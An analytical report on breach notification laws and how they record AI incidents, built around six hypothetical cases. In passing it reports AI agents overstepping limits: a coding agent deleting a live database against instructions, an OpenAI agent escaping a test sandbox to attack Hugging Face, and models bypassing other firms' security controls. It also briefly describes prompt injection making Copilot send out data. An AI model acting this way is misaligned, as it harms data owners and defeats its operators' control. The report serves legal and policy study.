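# Mandatory breach notifications as evidence of how deployed AI systems fail

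## Breach notification laws and the records they leave

A breach notification is a report that an organisation must by law make to the people affected or to an authority after personal data is exposed. California was the first American state to require one, in a law of 2002, according to Data Protection Report's *California tightens data breach notification timelines* (2025). The National Association of Attorneys General counts breach laws in all 50 states, the District of Columbia, Guam, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. These laws were meant to help people protect themselves. Someone who learns that a shop has lost their Social Security number, for example, can freeze their credit or watch their bank account. The laws were not meant to explain why computer systems fail, and neither were the later duties to notify investors and European regulators, which had different aims. All these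 duties produce records, whether online forms, sample letters or securities documents, and "filing" here means any of them.

Some breach notifications now concern AI systems that leaked data, exceeded their permissions, received data they should not have had, or gave an attacker a way in. These filings appeal to people who study how AI fails in ordinary use, because the other sources are weak. Public databases of AI incidents depend on press stories and volunteers, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that voluntary collections usually lack sensitive material that investigators would want, such as a system's own record of its reasoning. Breach notifications are compulsory, and the organisation must put its name to them and can face legal consequences if it misleads the reader.

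Whether mandatory notifications provide good evidence about AI comes down to three questions. What do the filings show about AI systems that fail? How do organisations describe the part AI played? Should the rules ask for more causal detail, meaning why an incident happened rather than what data got out and how many people it belonged to?

### Who must report, and who can read it

Each duty has a trigger, the legal condition that obliges an organisation to report. The triggers vary a good deal between duties, and so do the audiences for the reports.

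| Duty | Who reports | To whom | How fast | Can the public read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state breach laws | Organisations holding residents' personal data | The people affected; in 36 of 51 jurisdictions, a state authority too | 30 to 60 days where the law gives a number; elsewhere "without unreasonable delay" or similar | In 21 jurisdictions, through an online portal |
| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Listed companies | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and investors | Four business days after the company decides the incident is material | Yes |
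| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Organisations responsible for personal data | The national data protection authority | 72 hours | Not as a rule |
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems and of the most capable general-purpose models | National market surveillance authorities or the EU's AI Office | For high-risk systems, 15 days at most, and less for the gravest harms | Not as a rule |

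Among breach notification laws, state laws vary the most. As of 1 January 2026, only 20 of the 51 jurisdictions (the 50 states and the District of Columbia) set a deadline in days for notifying consumers, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026). California joined them in 2025. A business there must now notify residents within 30 days and, if the breach affects more than 500 of them, notify the state attorney general within 15 days of notifying them. Arizona requires a report to the state only when a breach affects more than 1,000 people, and allows 45 days, according to the *US state data breach notification chart*. The same breach can therefore leave a record in one state but not in another. California's earlier, vaguer wording allowed long delays. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse estimates that only about 10% of the state's notifications from 2020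 to 2025 with usable dates would have met a 30-day limit.

Not every report to a state becomes public. Thirty-six jurisdictions collect reports and 21 publish them, so at least 15 hold records that outsiders cannot look up online. Most jurisdictions (42) also exempt banks and other financial institutions that comply with the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. Those institutions report to federal regulators instead, and the regulators do not publish the reports. Even so, the public database of reported breaches that Privacy Rights Clearinghouse has kept since 2005 now contains more than 85,000 notifications.

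State portals often give little detail about a breach. The California Attorney General's *Search Data Security Breaches* page lists only the organisation, the date of the breach and the date of the report. Any information about the cause is in the sample letter linked from the organisation's name. The two dates can be far apart. In May 2026, for example, the Phia Group reported a breach dated July 2024. An organisation may also send letters about a breach that happened elsewhere, as when a bank writes to its customers about card numbers stolen from a shop.

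A 2023 rule under federal securities law requires a listed company to disclose a material cybersecurity incident to investors in Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for announcing important events between regular reports. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company has four business days to file, and Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* explains that this period starts when the company determines that the incident is material, rather than on the day of the break-in. The company must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely impact on the business. It can delay disclosure if the US Attorney General certifies that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

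Anyone can read a Form 8-K on the SEC's website, but few incidents appear there. Item 1.05 of the form requires companies to report only material incidents, and Morrison Foerster's lawyers say many public companies suffer immaterial ones almost daily. The rule may not last. In April 2026, five financial trade associations asked the SEC to rescind or narrow it, freewritings.law reported.

The European Union has several overlapping reporting duties. The main one for personal data comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires an organisation to tell its national authority within 72 hours if a breach poses a risk to people, according to SealMetrics' *Incident reporting*. The European Commission has proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and limiting the duty to high-risk breaches. Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* traces that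 proposal as far as the European Parliament in the summer of 2026. Other laws require separate reports for particular sectors and products, and Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* lists five of these laws.

The EU AI Act differs from the other entries in the table because its trigger concerns the AI system, not the data. *Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report any serious incident, which the Act defines as an AI incident or malfunction that leads to one of a listed set of grave harms. Few such reports are likely for some time, because the requirements for high-risk systems apply only from 2 December 2027 for one group of systems and 2 August 2028 for another, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

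Makers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for AI (quoted in act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). OpenAI has already disclosed one incident to that office, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026). Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act sets up a public register of such reports. The authorities' own information may also be incomplete. In November 2026 the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information on recent incidents, including how many there had been, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

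### AI involvement and AI failure

AI involvement means any part that an AI system played in an incident. AI failure is a narrower category, covering only incidents in which an AI system's output or action departed from what its operator intended or allowed. Many cases of AI involvement are not failures, so anyone who counts the two together will blame AI systems for thefts in which they did nothing unusual.

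The best-known official definition of an AI incident covers both use and malfunction. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an incident as an event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of several harms. Including "use" makes the definition very broad. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, is broader still, because it includes alleged harms and near misses in which an AI system is merely "implicated" (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). Such definitions suit a collector who would rather include too much than too little, but they are less helpful to someone who wants to know what broke.

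*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 public disclosures and classifies each by who acted. The AI agent acted in 380 records and was the target in 69. In 36, a person acted on something the AI had produced, and in the other two, someone had only coaxed a response out of a system. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for AI agents, and they state that their counts depend on who publishes and cannot give failure rates. The classification is still useful because it separates incidents such as a stolen password at an AI company from those in which an AI acted.

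To tell whether a breach was an AI failure, one has to know what the system's operator intended or allowed, as well as what the system did. An agent that breaks into a hospital on a criminal's orders has done exactly what its operator wanted. A list of stolen data does not include the operator's intentions or instructions.

Not every AI failure leads to a filing. In one of the registry's records, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025, during a freeze on changes and after repeated instructions not to change anything. This was a clear failure, but American breach laws generally require notification only when someone obtains personal data without authority, and deleting data does not meet that condition.

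An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as opening files or sending messages, through tools and credentials it has been given. Its ability to act changes what can go wrong. Typically, ordinary software gives a language model a task and a list of tools. The model requests the use of one, for example to search a mailbox. The software carries out the request under the agent's login and returns the result, and the model chooses its next step. This loop may run many times before a person looks at anything.

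Unlike a plain chatbot, an AI agent can take wrong actions as well as give wrong answers. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with remote access to a user's machine that changed the system until the computer no longer worked. They also list excessive access, meaning more tools or privileges than the task requires, among the causes of such incidents. Agents with valid credentials complicate breach reporting because the server that holds the files may be unable to distinguish their requests from other authorised requests.

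### Six test cases

Six short examples are enough to test how each legal definition treats AI.

(A) An insurance clerk pastes customer records into a public chatbot that the insurer has not approved. The chatbot summarises them as asked, and the company that runs it now holds a copy.

(B) A customer asks a shop's chatbot about a late parcel. The chatbot replies with another customer's name, address and order history.

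(C) A company gives its AI agent a valid login so it can sort support requests. The agent opens payroll records it was never meant to access and emails some of them to an outsider.

(D) A vendor sells an AI assistant that connects to its clients' databases, and the vendor stores the access keys. A thief steals the keys and uses them to copy the clients' records, while the assistant works normally.

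(E) A criminal uses an AI model to write the code for an attack on a hospital. The hospital's own AI systems, if it has any, play no part.

(F) An AI agent run by another organisation breaks into a company's network without being told to, and reads personal data there.

Cases B, C and F are AI failures. The system's output in B, and its actions in C and F, went outside what the operator intended or allowed. Case A is a failure of staff control known as shadow AI, in which staff use AI tools that their organisation has not approved. Case D is a failure of the vendor's security, and would have happened the same way if the vendor had sold accounting software. Case E is not a failure of a deployed system, because the model did what its user wanted.

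Some of these verdicts are debatable. The chatbot in B may have accurately repeated a record that badly written software gave it. B still counts because the definition is based on the system's output, but an engineer would look for the fault outside the model. If the chatbot in A later repeated the insurer's records to a stranger, A would resemble B. The developer of the model in E might well call the episode a failure if it had trained the model to refuse such requests, but the hospital, which has to write the breach notification, is in no position to judge that.

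Case C is harder to classify because someone at the company chose how much the login could reach. It is better read as an AI failure than as careless access control alone, even if the agent's instructions never ruled out the payroll folder, because a permission left open by mistake does not show that the company meant the agent to use it. An outsider may also have steered the agent by planting instructions in something it read (prompt injection). In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send out data without the user clicking on the message, though Kumar and colleagues found no record of harm to a customer. An agent that follows planted instructions has still departed from its operator's intentions, so the case would remain an AI failure even if an attacker was involved.

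F has happened, though it may sound the most far-fetched of the six. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a closed test environment during a security evaluation, through a previously unknown software flaw, and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) describes the sequence of events. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister announced that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to the country's healthcare systems, reportedly without direct instruction (Ghoshal, 2026, *Wait, AI is hacking government networks now?*). The agent that attacked Hugging Face was under test, so one can dispute whether it was a "deployed" system, but the distinction makes no difference to the organisation attacked.

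The duty to notify falls on whoever held the data, but in a case like F someone else knows what the agent was supposed to be doing, so the filing may leave this out. When Hugging Face published its account, it could tell that an autonomous agent had carried out the attack, but not which model was behind it. OpenAI identified its own agent only the following week. If Hugging Face had needed to send a breach notification in the meantime, it could have described an unknown attacker using AI, which is case E.

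## When American state law treats an AI failure as a breach

Before it notifies anyone, an organisation in Hugging Face's position must decide whether the event was legally a breach. In the United States, that depends on state definitions whose main wording is more than twenty years old. California's and Washington's definitions are worth comparing because they share their central wording but differ in ways that change the result for some of the six test cases.

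### The elements of the definition

The California and Washington statutes both define a "breach of the security of the system" as an unauthorised acquisition of data that "compromises the security, confidentiality, or integrity" of personal information. Only California's definition is limited to computerised data. An organisation that has had such a breach must notify every resident whose information "was, or is reasonably believed to have been, acquired by an unauthorized person". The California text comes from Counsel Stack, a legal research service, and the Washington text from the Washington State Legislature's *Chapter 19.255 RCW*.

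Neither statute defines acquisition. In ordinary use the word means more than access. A visitor who glances at a record on an unlocked screen has accessed it but arguably has not acquired it. Officials do not always keep to this distinction. The Washington attorney general's *2024 Data Breach Report* lists a person "sifting through sensitive documents left out on a desk" as an example of "unauthorized access". The report also counts clerical errors, such as sending W-2 forms (annual wage statements) to the wrong recipient. So a breach can occur without an attacker, and even if the recipient did not want the data. A chatbot or agent that sends data to the wrong person makes much the same mistake as a clerk who sends a W-2 to the wrong recipient.

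Authorisation is harder to establish because the word could refer to what a login permits or to what the organisation allows its holder to do, and the statutes do not specify which. With human staff, job descriptions and policies usually show what the organisation allowed. A nurse who looks up a celebrity's file out of curiosity, for example, is acting without authority even though the password worked. For an AI agent, the only evidence of what the organisation allowed may be its permissions and a few lines of instructions.

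The information must also be of a listed kind. Both states list a person's name together with a Social Security number, a driver's licence number, a financial account number with any code needed to use it, medical or health insance information, or biometric data such as a fingerprint. Both also list an email address with its password. California adds genetic data and data from number-plate readers. Washington adds full dates of birth and student identification numbers, and it covers listed items even without a name if they would let someone commit identity theft. Neither state lists a name with a postal address and purchase history. Encrypted data generally falls outside both laws unless the intruder also obtained the means to read it.

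Washington, unlike California, exempts an organisation from notifying anyone if the breach "is not reasonably likely to subject consumers to a risk of harm". The organisation makes this judgment itself, and nothing in the chapter requires it to send its reasoning to the state. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm that summarises the state laws, lists no such threshold for California.

California and Washington require a report to the attorney general only when a single breach affects more than 500 of the state's residents. In smaller breaches, only the people affected must be notified, so a leak that exposed 400 Californians and 400 Washingtonians would not have to be reported to either attorney general. The threshold is hard to apply to chatbots, which may leak one record at a time. If the same fault causes 600 wrong replies over three months, each about a different customer, the company could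 treat them as one breach or as 600, and neither statute has a rule for counting them. Washington lets banks and health providers follow federal rules on notifying customers but, unlike many states, still requires them to notify the attorney general.

### Software as an "agent" or an "unauthorized person"

Under both statutes, "good faith acquisition of personal information by an employee or agent" of the organisation is not a breach if it is for the organisation's own purposes and the information "is not used or subject to further unauthorized disclosure". Without this exception, an employer might have to notify everyone in a file because a payroll clerk opened it by mistake.

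California's 2002 law already had this wording, and "agent" there has its old legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf and under their control, such as a contractor or a lawyer. An AI agent also acts on the company's behalf, under a login the company issued, but the law of agency deals with people and organisations, which can agree to act for someone and can owe duties to them. "Good faith" is also a state of mind, so a court would have to find it either in the program or in the people who deployed it. Looking to the people seems more natural, but it makes the exception unnecessary. If the software is only the company's tool, then the company has read its own data, and no one else has acquired anything.

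Taken literally, the exception would stop protecting an acquisition once the information was used at all, even honestly in the course of business. Nevada's version, in Public.Law's *NRS 603A.020*, withdraws the protection only when someone uses the information "for a purpose unrelated to the data collector" or when there is further unauthorised disclosure, so honest business use does not end it. The Massachusetts definition, as IT Law Wiki quotes it, excuses a "good faith but unauthorized acquisition", which makes clear that the insider may have lacked permission. Massachusetts also treats "unauthorized use" alone as a possible breach, though only where there is a substantial risk of identity theft or fraud. An agent that misused data it was allowed to hold could therefore fall under the Massachusetts law but not California's.

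An AI system almost certainly cannot be the "unauthorized person". Washington's chapter has no general definition of "person", but its section on payment cards defines businesses and vendors with a list of individuals, partnerships, corporations, government bodies and other "legal or commercial" entities, and software is none of these.

An AI agent's legal status doesn't matter when a human or a company ends up with the data. Malicious software has raised the same issue for years. When a virus copies customer records to a criminal's server, the criminal has acquired them, whatever the legal status of the virus. This reasoning fails when nobody ends up with the data. Unlike a virus, which someone wrote for a purpose, an agent that opens the wrong folder may be acting for no one except the company that owns the folder.

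The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 9A.90.030*, a criminal statute, defines malware as instructions designed with malicious intent and excludes software that "causes unintentional harm due to some deficiency". This definition doesn't apply to breach notification. Most AI failures would fall under "deficiency", but the breach statute has no matching provision for unintended harm.

### The six test cases under the definition

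The table assumes that the records in every case except B include listed data, such as Social Security numbers. The answers come from reading the two texts, not from any court ruling on these facts.

| Case | AI failure? | California | Washington | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clerk pastes records into a chatbot | No | Uncertain, leaning yes | Uncertain; the harm exception may apply | Whether the chatbot company is an "unauthorized person" |
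| B: chatbot reveals another customer's order | Yes | No | No | Name, address and orders are not listed data |
| C: agent opens payroll records and emails some out | Yes | Yes for records emailed; probably no for the rest | Same, subject to the harm exception | Whether anyone outside obtained the record |
| D: thief uses a vendor's stolen keys | No | Yes | Yes | A thief copied the records |
| E: criminal attacks a hospital with AI-written code | No | Yes, if the criminal obtained patient data | Same | As for any other hacking |
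| F: another organisation's agent breaks in | Yes | Probably yes | Uncertain; the harm exception may apply | Whether reading counts as acquiring |

The definition of a breach depends on the kind of data and who ended up with it, which has little to do with whether an AI system went wrong. D and E are the clearest breaches, though neither is an AI failure, while B is an AI failure on any reasonable view and requires no notification.

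Small changes to the facts can reverse some of these answers. If the shop in B were a pharmacy, the order history could reveal a medical condition, and the company would probably have to notify that one customer. In D, the duty to notify residents falls on the vendor's clients, who own the data. A vendor must tell its clients about a breach of personal data it holds for them, but that duty may not apply here because this vendor held keys, not records.

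Case A is uncertain because the clerk was allowed to see the records. Nothing unauthorised happened until the clerk pasted them into the chatbot, which sent a copy to the company that runs it. That company is a legal person the insurer never approved, so on a plain reading an unauthorised person has acquired the data. This is true even though the clerk handed the data over, just as it would be if a clerk posted wage statements to the wrong address.

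The good-faith exception doesn't cover what the clerk did, even though it was for the insurer's work, because the exception excludes "further unauthorized disclosure" and pasting the records was one. The insurer could better argue that the chatbot company merely processed the data on its behalf, much as an email provider does, so confidentiality was never compromised. That argument is plausible if the terms of the clerk's account bar the provider from reusing what users type, but weak if the provider's staff can read conversations or the provider trains new models on them. In California, the insurer needs an argument of this kind to succeed if it is to avoid notification. Washington also lets it skip notification if it decides that a copy on the chatbot company's servers is unlikely to harm anyone. The absence of shadow AI from Washington's records would therefore be weak evidence that staff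 rarely do this.

The law treats two events in Case C differently. Suppose the agent opened 5,000 payroll records and emailed 30 of them to an outsider. The outsider is an unauthorised person, and the good-faith exception does not apply once the data has left the company. The breach would be even clearer if the outsider had planted instructions to obtain the records. The employer must write to the 30 people whose records were emailed, although in Washington it is exempt if it can show that harm is unlikely.

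The agent's access to the other 4,970 records was probably unauthorised, because the company never meant it to read payroll files, even though the login was valid. But the employer has a duty to notify only if an unauthorised person also acquired the data, and no one clearly did. The model's developer may have received the text of every file, because many companies use models that run on the developer's servers. But a developer under contract to handle that data is an authorised recipient, and may well be the company's "agent" in the traditional legal sense, even though the AI agent is not.

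So the employer would probably write to 30 people, and neither attorney general would hear about the incident. The result could change if the employer could not tell which records the agent had sent, because the duty extends to data that the employer reasonably believes someone acquired. Poor logs might therefore increase the number of letters a company has to send.

In case F the agent had no permission of any kind. Acquisition is also easier to show than for a human intruder who only looked around, because a language model can read a record only after the text reaches the computer that runs it. Unless that computer is inside the victim's own network, the organisation operating the agent has held a copy, if only briefly. The organisation did not want the data, but the same was true of the person who received the wrong wage statements. A court might still decide that a momentary copy is not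 an acquisition. In Washington the victim might not need to argue the point, because it could conclude that residents faced no real risk if the agent's operator were a known company that promised to delete everything.

### Washington's recommendation on AI agents

The Washington attorney general's office published its annual report on data breaches on 9 November 2026. The report recommends that state lawmakers require organisations that use AI to notify residents when an AI agent "gains access" to their personal data "without authorization", according to Law360's *Wash. AG Proposes Notice Rule On AI Personal Data Access*.

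That wording would change the present law in two ways. It refers to access, so no one would have to show that anybody acquired the data. It also names the AI agent as the one gaining access, so no one would have to find an unauthorised person. In case C, if the access counted as unauthorised, the employer would have to tell all 5,000 people whose records the agent opened, not only the 30 whose records it emailed. If the 500-resident threshold stayed the same and most of those people lived in Washington, the employer would also have to report to the attorney general.

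"Without authorization" is as vague in this wording as in the existing statute, so a company could still argue that an agent with a valid login had all the authority it needed. It is also unclear who would have to act in case F. The victim may not use AI, and the organisation whose agent read the records has no list of the victim's customers and may not know whose records they were. Law360's sentence is only a journalist's summary, and a bill could deal with both problems. The treatment of case A would not change, because a chatbot that receives pasted records did not act to gain access to them.

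The reasons on record are general and apply to the whole set of recommendations. KIRO 7's *Data breaches hit Washington 197 times in latest attorney general report* (2026) quotes Attorney General Nick Brown as saying that "as threats to data security evolve" the state's approach "must evolve as well". The Washington State Attorney General's Office's *AG’s annual Data Breach Report recommends stronger protections for Washingtonians’ personal information* describes the proposed changes as a way to "further ensure Washingtonians are notified when their personal information is compromised". Other recommendations in the set would expand the list of covered data to include, for example, precise geolocation, Tribal enrolment numbers, and the last four digits of a Social Security number when they appear with a name. None of these additions would obviously cover the name, address and order history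 in case B.

The timing suggests a more specific motive, though this is an inference. The report covers notices the office received up to 23 July 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Washington Saw 197 Data Breaches, 3.5M Notices to Residents* (2026). Much of the news about AI agents breaking into other organisations' systems came between that date and the report's publication. Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by 30 September OpenAI had sent incident notices to 100 outside organisations about "misaligned activity" by its models, including cases in which a model "bypassed a third party’s security controls". Each recipient then had to work out whether it owed its own customers anything.

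Law360's summary mentions a duty to inform residents of the access but not a duty to explain how it happened. The notices that Washington already requires don't have to give a cause either. The proposal would still help anyone studying AI failures, because a company would send such a notice only if an AI agent had gained access without authority. The notice itself would therefore record AI involvement, and usually a failure, which no element of the present definition ensures.

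Washington's legislature may well listen to the attorney general. It passed the state's 2015 breach law at the attorney general's request and updated it in 2019, according to *Policy Look*, a guide to the law from the Washington State Attorney General's Office.

### Whether existing law is already enough

There is a good case that Washington does not need the new rule. The existing definition applies however the data gets out. It covers a stolen laptop, a misdirected letter and a virus without mentioning any of them, and an AI agent is one more way for data to end up in the wrong hands. If an outsider does get the data, as in the second half of case C, the company must notify residents regardless of the legal status of software. In case F there is a company behind the agent, and a company is a person in law. The attorney general's guide also summarises the duty without the word "person":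 organisations must notify any resident whom an unauthorised acquisition of data puts at risk of harm. That leaves only the agent that opens a file and does nothing further with it. Residents could do little if they were told about this, and the law has never required notification when an employee did the same thing by honest mistake.

Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, has gone furthest in asserting that existing law covers AI. In February 2026 he issued an 11-page memorandum on the subject. Its central message, according to CBIA's *AG Confirms Existing State Laws Cover AI Use* (2026), is that using AI exempts no one from existing law. Tong's office lists privacy and data security laws among those the memorandum covers, alongside civil rights, unfair trade practices and antitrust. The law firm Buchalter titled its commentary *States Do Not Need an AI Law to Enforce AI* (2026).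 A separate report from Tong's office on its 2025 enforcement work addresses breaches more directly. According to Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog, the office states there that Connecticut's data breach statute applies to the use of chatbots, along with the statutes on privacy and on unfair and deceptive practices.

A breach statute can apply to chatbots without settling which chatbot errors are breaches. In Case B, the breach law applies to the shop and its chatbot as it does to any business, but on the facts given the shop does not have to notify anyone. Under the memorandum's privacy guidance, as summarised in *Old Dog, New Tricks* (Charfoos and Reed, 2026), businesses must honour requests for access and deletion even after the data has gone into an AI system. That rule is useful, but it does not help decide whether an agent with a valid login has "acquired" a payroll file. Connecticut's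 position is also easier to hold in Connecticut, where the breach statute covers unauthorised access as well as acquisition, than in California or Washington, where the statutes use only the narrower term, "acquisition".

The comparison with the honest employee is also weaker than it looks. An employer can ask an employee what they read, whether they kept a copy and whether they told anyone, and can discipline them for lying, but it depends on logs to learn what an AI agent did. If the logs are incomplete, the employer is guessing when it claims that the agent opened the file and did nothing further, and residents might reasonably want to know that.

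Other laws do not fill this gap. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Such a suit can lead to penalties for a developer, but it does not give notice to the person whose record an agent opened.

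On balance, existing law covers most incidents in which an AI failure gives an outsider listed data. It probably does not cover an agent that exceeds its permissions inside the company that runs it, so the Washington proposal would make a real difference there. The proposal would also make the definition clearer, which matters because the organisation is the first to decide whether its own incident meets it. When the wording is unclear, a company that would rather not notify can choose the reading that doesn't require it to, and usually no one outside will learn that there was a question.

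Uncertainty about what counts as a breach can lead a company to give notice late. According to Connecticut's enforcement report, the notice period starts when a company becomes aware of "suspicious activity", not when it determines the full effect on personal information. Tong's office sent 63 warning letters about late notices in 2025. Inside Privacy points out that the report does not explain what a company should do when it has seen something suspicious but has no reason yet to think that personal data was involved. An AI agent that opens an unexpected folder could put a company in that position. In California the 30 days run from "discovery or notification" of the breach, so a message from an AI developer that its agent has been inside a company's systems could start the period, if what happened there was a breach.

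## What state filings record about the cause of a breach

An organisation that decides it has had a breach must describe it in a letter to the people affected, and often on a web form for the state. States differ in how much they require about the cause. Maine's form has tick-boxes for the cause, Washington's law does not require organisations to state it, and Massachusetts law forbids them from explaining it to residents.

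### Forms, letters and summary tables

| State | What the state receives about cause | What the state publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Maine | Tick-boxes, free text under "Other", and a copy of the letter | The completed form and the letter, until the database went offline in 2026 |
| Washington | A sample letter; no required statement of cause | The notices, plus statistics that use three causes |
| California | A sample letter and, on the form launched in 2012, the "type of breach" | The letter, with the organisation's name and two dates |
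| North Carolina | Details of how the breach occurred | Annual totals by type of breach |
| Massachusetts | The nature of the breach | A summary table without letters |

Of these five, Maine has the most informative public form. One entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices*, from CNB Bank in Pennsylvania, gives the number of people affected (2,401, one of them in Maine), the dates of the breach and its discovery, and the kind of data taken. The only field about cause is "Description of the Breach", where the bank ticked "Other" and typed that someone had got into an employee's email account through phishing. The bank misspelled "compromise", so a keyword search for that word would miss the entry.

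Other Maine filings show boxes for "External system breach (hacking)", "Internal system breach" and "Inadvertent disclosure", and an organisation can tick more than one. After a breach in May 2023 that affected 1.3 million people, a law firm ticked hacking and "Other" for its client and added "MOVEit Software Vulnerability". Only this free text identified the software, a file-transfer product with a flaw that led hundreds of organisations to report breaches. None of the boxes in these filings mentions AI, so an organisation would also have to use the free text to identify an AI system.

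Maine's filings can be useful for finding small AI incidents, but they are no longer publicly searchable. CNB Bank's filing concerned a single resident, far below the reporting thresholds in Washington and California. The state has suspended its public database after fake entries, as Muncaster reported in *Maine Takes Breach Reporting Portal Offline After Fake Entries* (2026). Organisations can still file. Anyone who wants an existing report has to ask for it, according to the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Security Breaches* page.

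In Washington, the report to the attorney general must include the number of residents affected, the types of data, the dates of the breach and its discovery, a summary of the steps taken to contain it, and a sample letter. This list comes from Klinedinst's *DBN Statutes*, a law firm's summary last updated in February 2024. The law does not require the report to state a cause, though the containment steps may suggest one. If a company reports revoking an AI agent's login, for example, the agent's access was probably part of the problem. The state publishes the notices and *Data Breach Notifications Affecting Washington Residents*, a dataset of statistics drawn from them. Its figures on cause must therefore depend on what organisations volunteer.

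California collects at least one detail that its public list leaves out, the "type of breach". Organisations had to enter it on the state's online form when the form launched in 2012, according to LexBlog's *California Attorney General Launches Online Breach Reporting Form* (2012). California's model letter, which LegiPlex reproduces in the text of a bill, has a section headed "What Happened?". The statute requires only a general description there, and only if the organisation can determine one by the time it writes.

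Massachusetts does the opposite. Chapter 93H of its General Laws requires an organisation to tell the state the nature of the breach but to leave it out of the letter to residents. A company with customers in both states therefore cannot send everyone the same letter. The state does not publish the explanation either. In its report on 2025 filings, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse found that Massachusetts, Texas, Indiana and Oregon published summary tables without letters. Those four states accounted for more than half of the year's published notifications, over 4,100 in all, and their public records gave at most a general label such as "hacking".

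North Carolina publishes fuller totals. Its Department of Justice's *2025 Data Breach Report* counts 2,349 breaches: 1,809 from hacking, 378 from phishing, 124 from accidental release, 24 from theft by employees or contractors, and 14 from lost data or stolen equipment. These figures add up to the total, so the department assigned every breach a type. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, working from public filings across the country, could not determine the cause of half the breach events it recorded for the same year. North Carolina's officials may learn more about breaches than the public does, or they may assign types on weak evidence.

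The department gives two counts of ransomware reports for 2025, 570 in its text and 1,298 in its chart. Only the larger count fits the statement that ransomware contributed to more than half of all breaches. The smaller is probably a copying error, because it is also the number of breaches involving email.

Neither North Carolina's five types nor Washington's list of required contents includes AI, and California's form had no field for it at launch. North Carolina's report has a section on AI, but it covers scams and the personal information people type into AI tools, and it contains no count of incidents. Organisations in these states can mention AI in a filing, but no field prompts them to, so a filing that doesn't mention AI is very weak evidence that no AI system was involved.

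### Washington's three causes

Organisations reported 197 breaches to Washington State in the period covered by its 2026 report and sent residents more than 3.5 million notices, according to the state Attorney General's Office. Cyberattacks caused 139 of the breaches, or about 71%, KIRO 7 reported. Of those, 86 involved ransomware, which criminals use to lock an organisation out of its own data and demand payment. The other 58 breaches fall under the state's two remaining categories, "theft or mistake" and "unauthorized access".

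The 3.5 million figure counts notices, not people, so someone affected by three breaches may receive three notices. The total also depends heavily on a few large incidents. Two years earlier the state counted 11.6 million notices, more than its population, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *WA data breaches have reached all-time high, AG report finds* (2024). No breach in the 2026 report affected a million or more residents. A fall in notices is therefore weak evidence that breaches have become less common, and it doesn't show what caused them.

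The Washington State Office of the Attorney General defines the three causes on its statistics page. In a cyberattack, a third party "deliberately attempts to access secured data" by technical means, such as ransomware or a phishing email. Theft or mistake covers accidental losses, including the misdirected W-2 forms, and thefts in which the data was incidental, such as the theft of a laptop that happens to contain patient records. Unauthorised access means that "an unauthorized person purposefully accesses secure data", for example over an unsecured network or by looking through papers on a desk.

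All three definitions depend on what a person intended. They work tolerably well when the person is a burglar or a clerk, but an AI agent can gain access to data without anyone intending it. The table sorts the six test cases into Washington's causes and Maine's boxes, assuming that each case involves listed data and enough residents to require a report. The placements are interpretations of the published wording, because neither state has ruled on such facts.

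| Case | AI failure? | Washington's cause | Maine's closest box |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: clerk pastes records into a chatbot | No | Theft or mistake | Inadvertent disclosure |
| B: chatbot reveals another customer's record | Yes | Theft or mistake | Inadvertent disclosure |
| C: agent opens payroll records and emails some out | Yes | Theft or mistake, or cyberattack if an outsider planted instructions | Inadvertent disclosure or internal system breach |
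| D: thief uses a vendor's stolen keys | No | Cyberattack | External system breach |
| E: criminal attacks a hospital with AI-written code | No | Cyberattack | External system breach |
| F: another organisation's agent breaks in | Yes | Probably cyberattack | External system breach |

Every AI failure in the table shares a category with breaches that were not AI failures. Cases B and C are in the same category as case A, which involved a clerk, and as misdirected wage statements and stolen laptops. Case F is the only AI failure among the table's three cyberattacks, and the other two involved a thief and a criminal. The annual totals would count case F only as one of 139 cyberattacks. The totals don't set a useful upper limit on the number of AI failures either, because such failures could be in either of the two categories.

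Case C is the hardest to classify. The agent opens payroll files it has no legitimate reason to open, roughly as the person looking through papers on a desk does, but the definition of "unauthorised access" requires a person, as the breach statute does. The agent's emails to an outsider fit "theft or mistake" better. If the outsider planted the instructions that the agent followed, the case becomes a cyberattack because a third party has deliberately tried to reach secured data, even though the agent opens the same files and sends the same emails.

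The wording fits case F badly for another reason: the company that runs the agent is the third party, and it did not deliberately attempt anything. The victim would probably still report a cyberattack, because it may know as little about the intruder as Hugging Face did at first.

### How often the letters explain the cause

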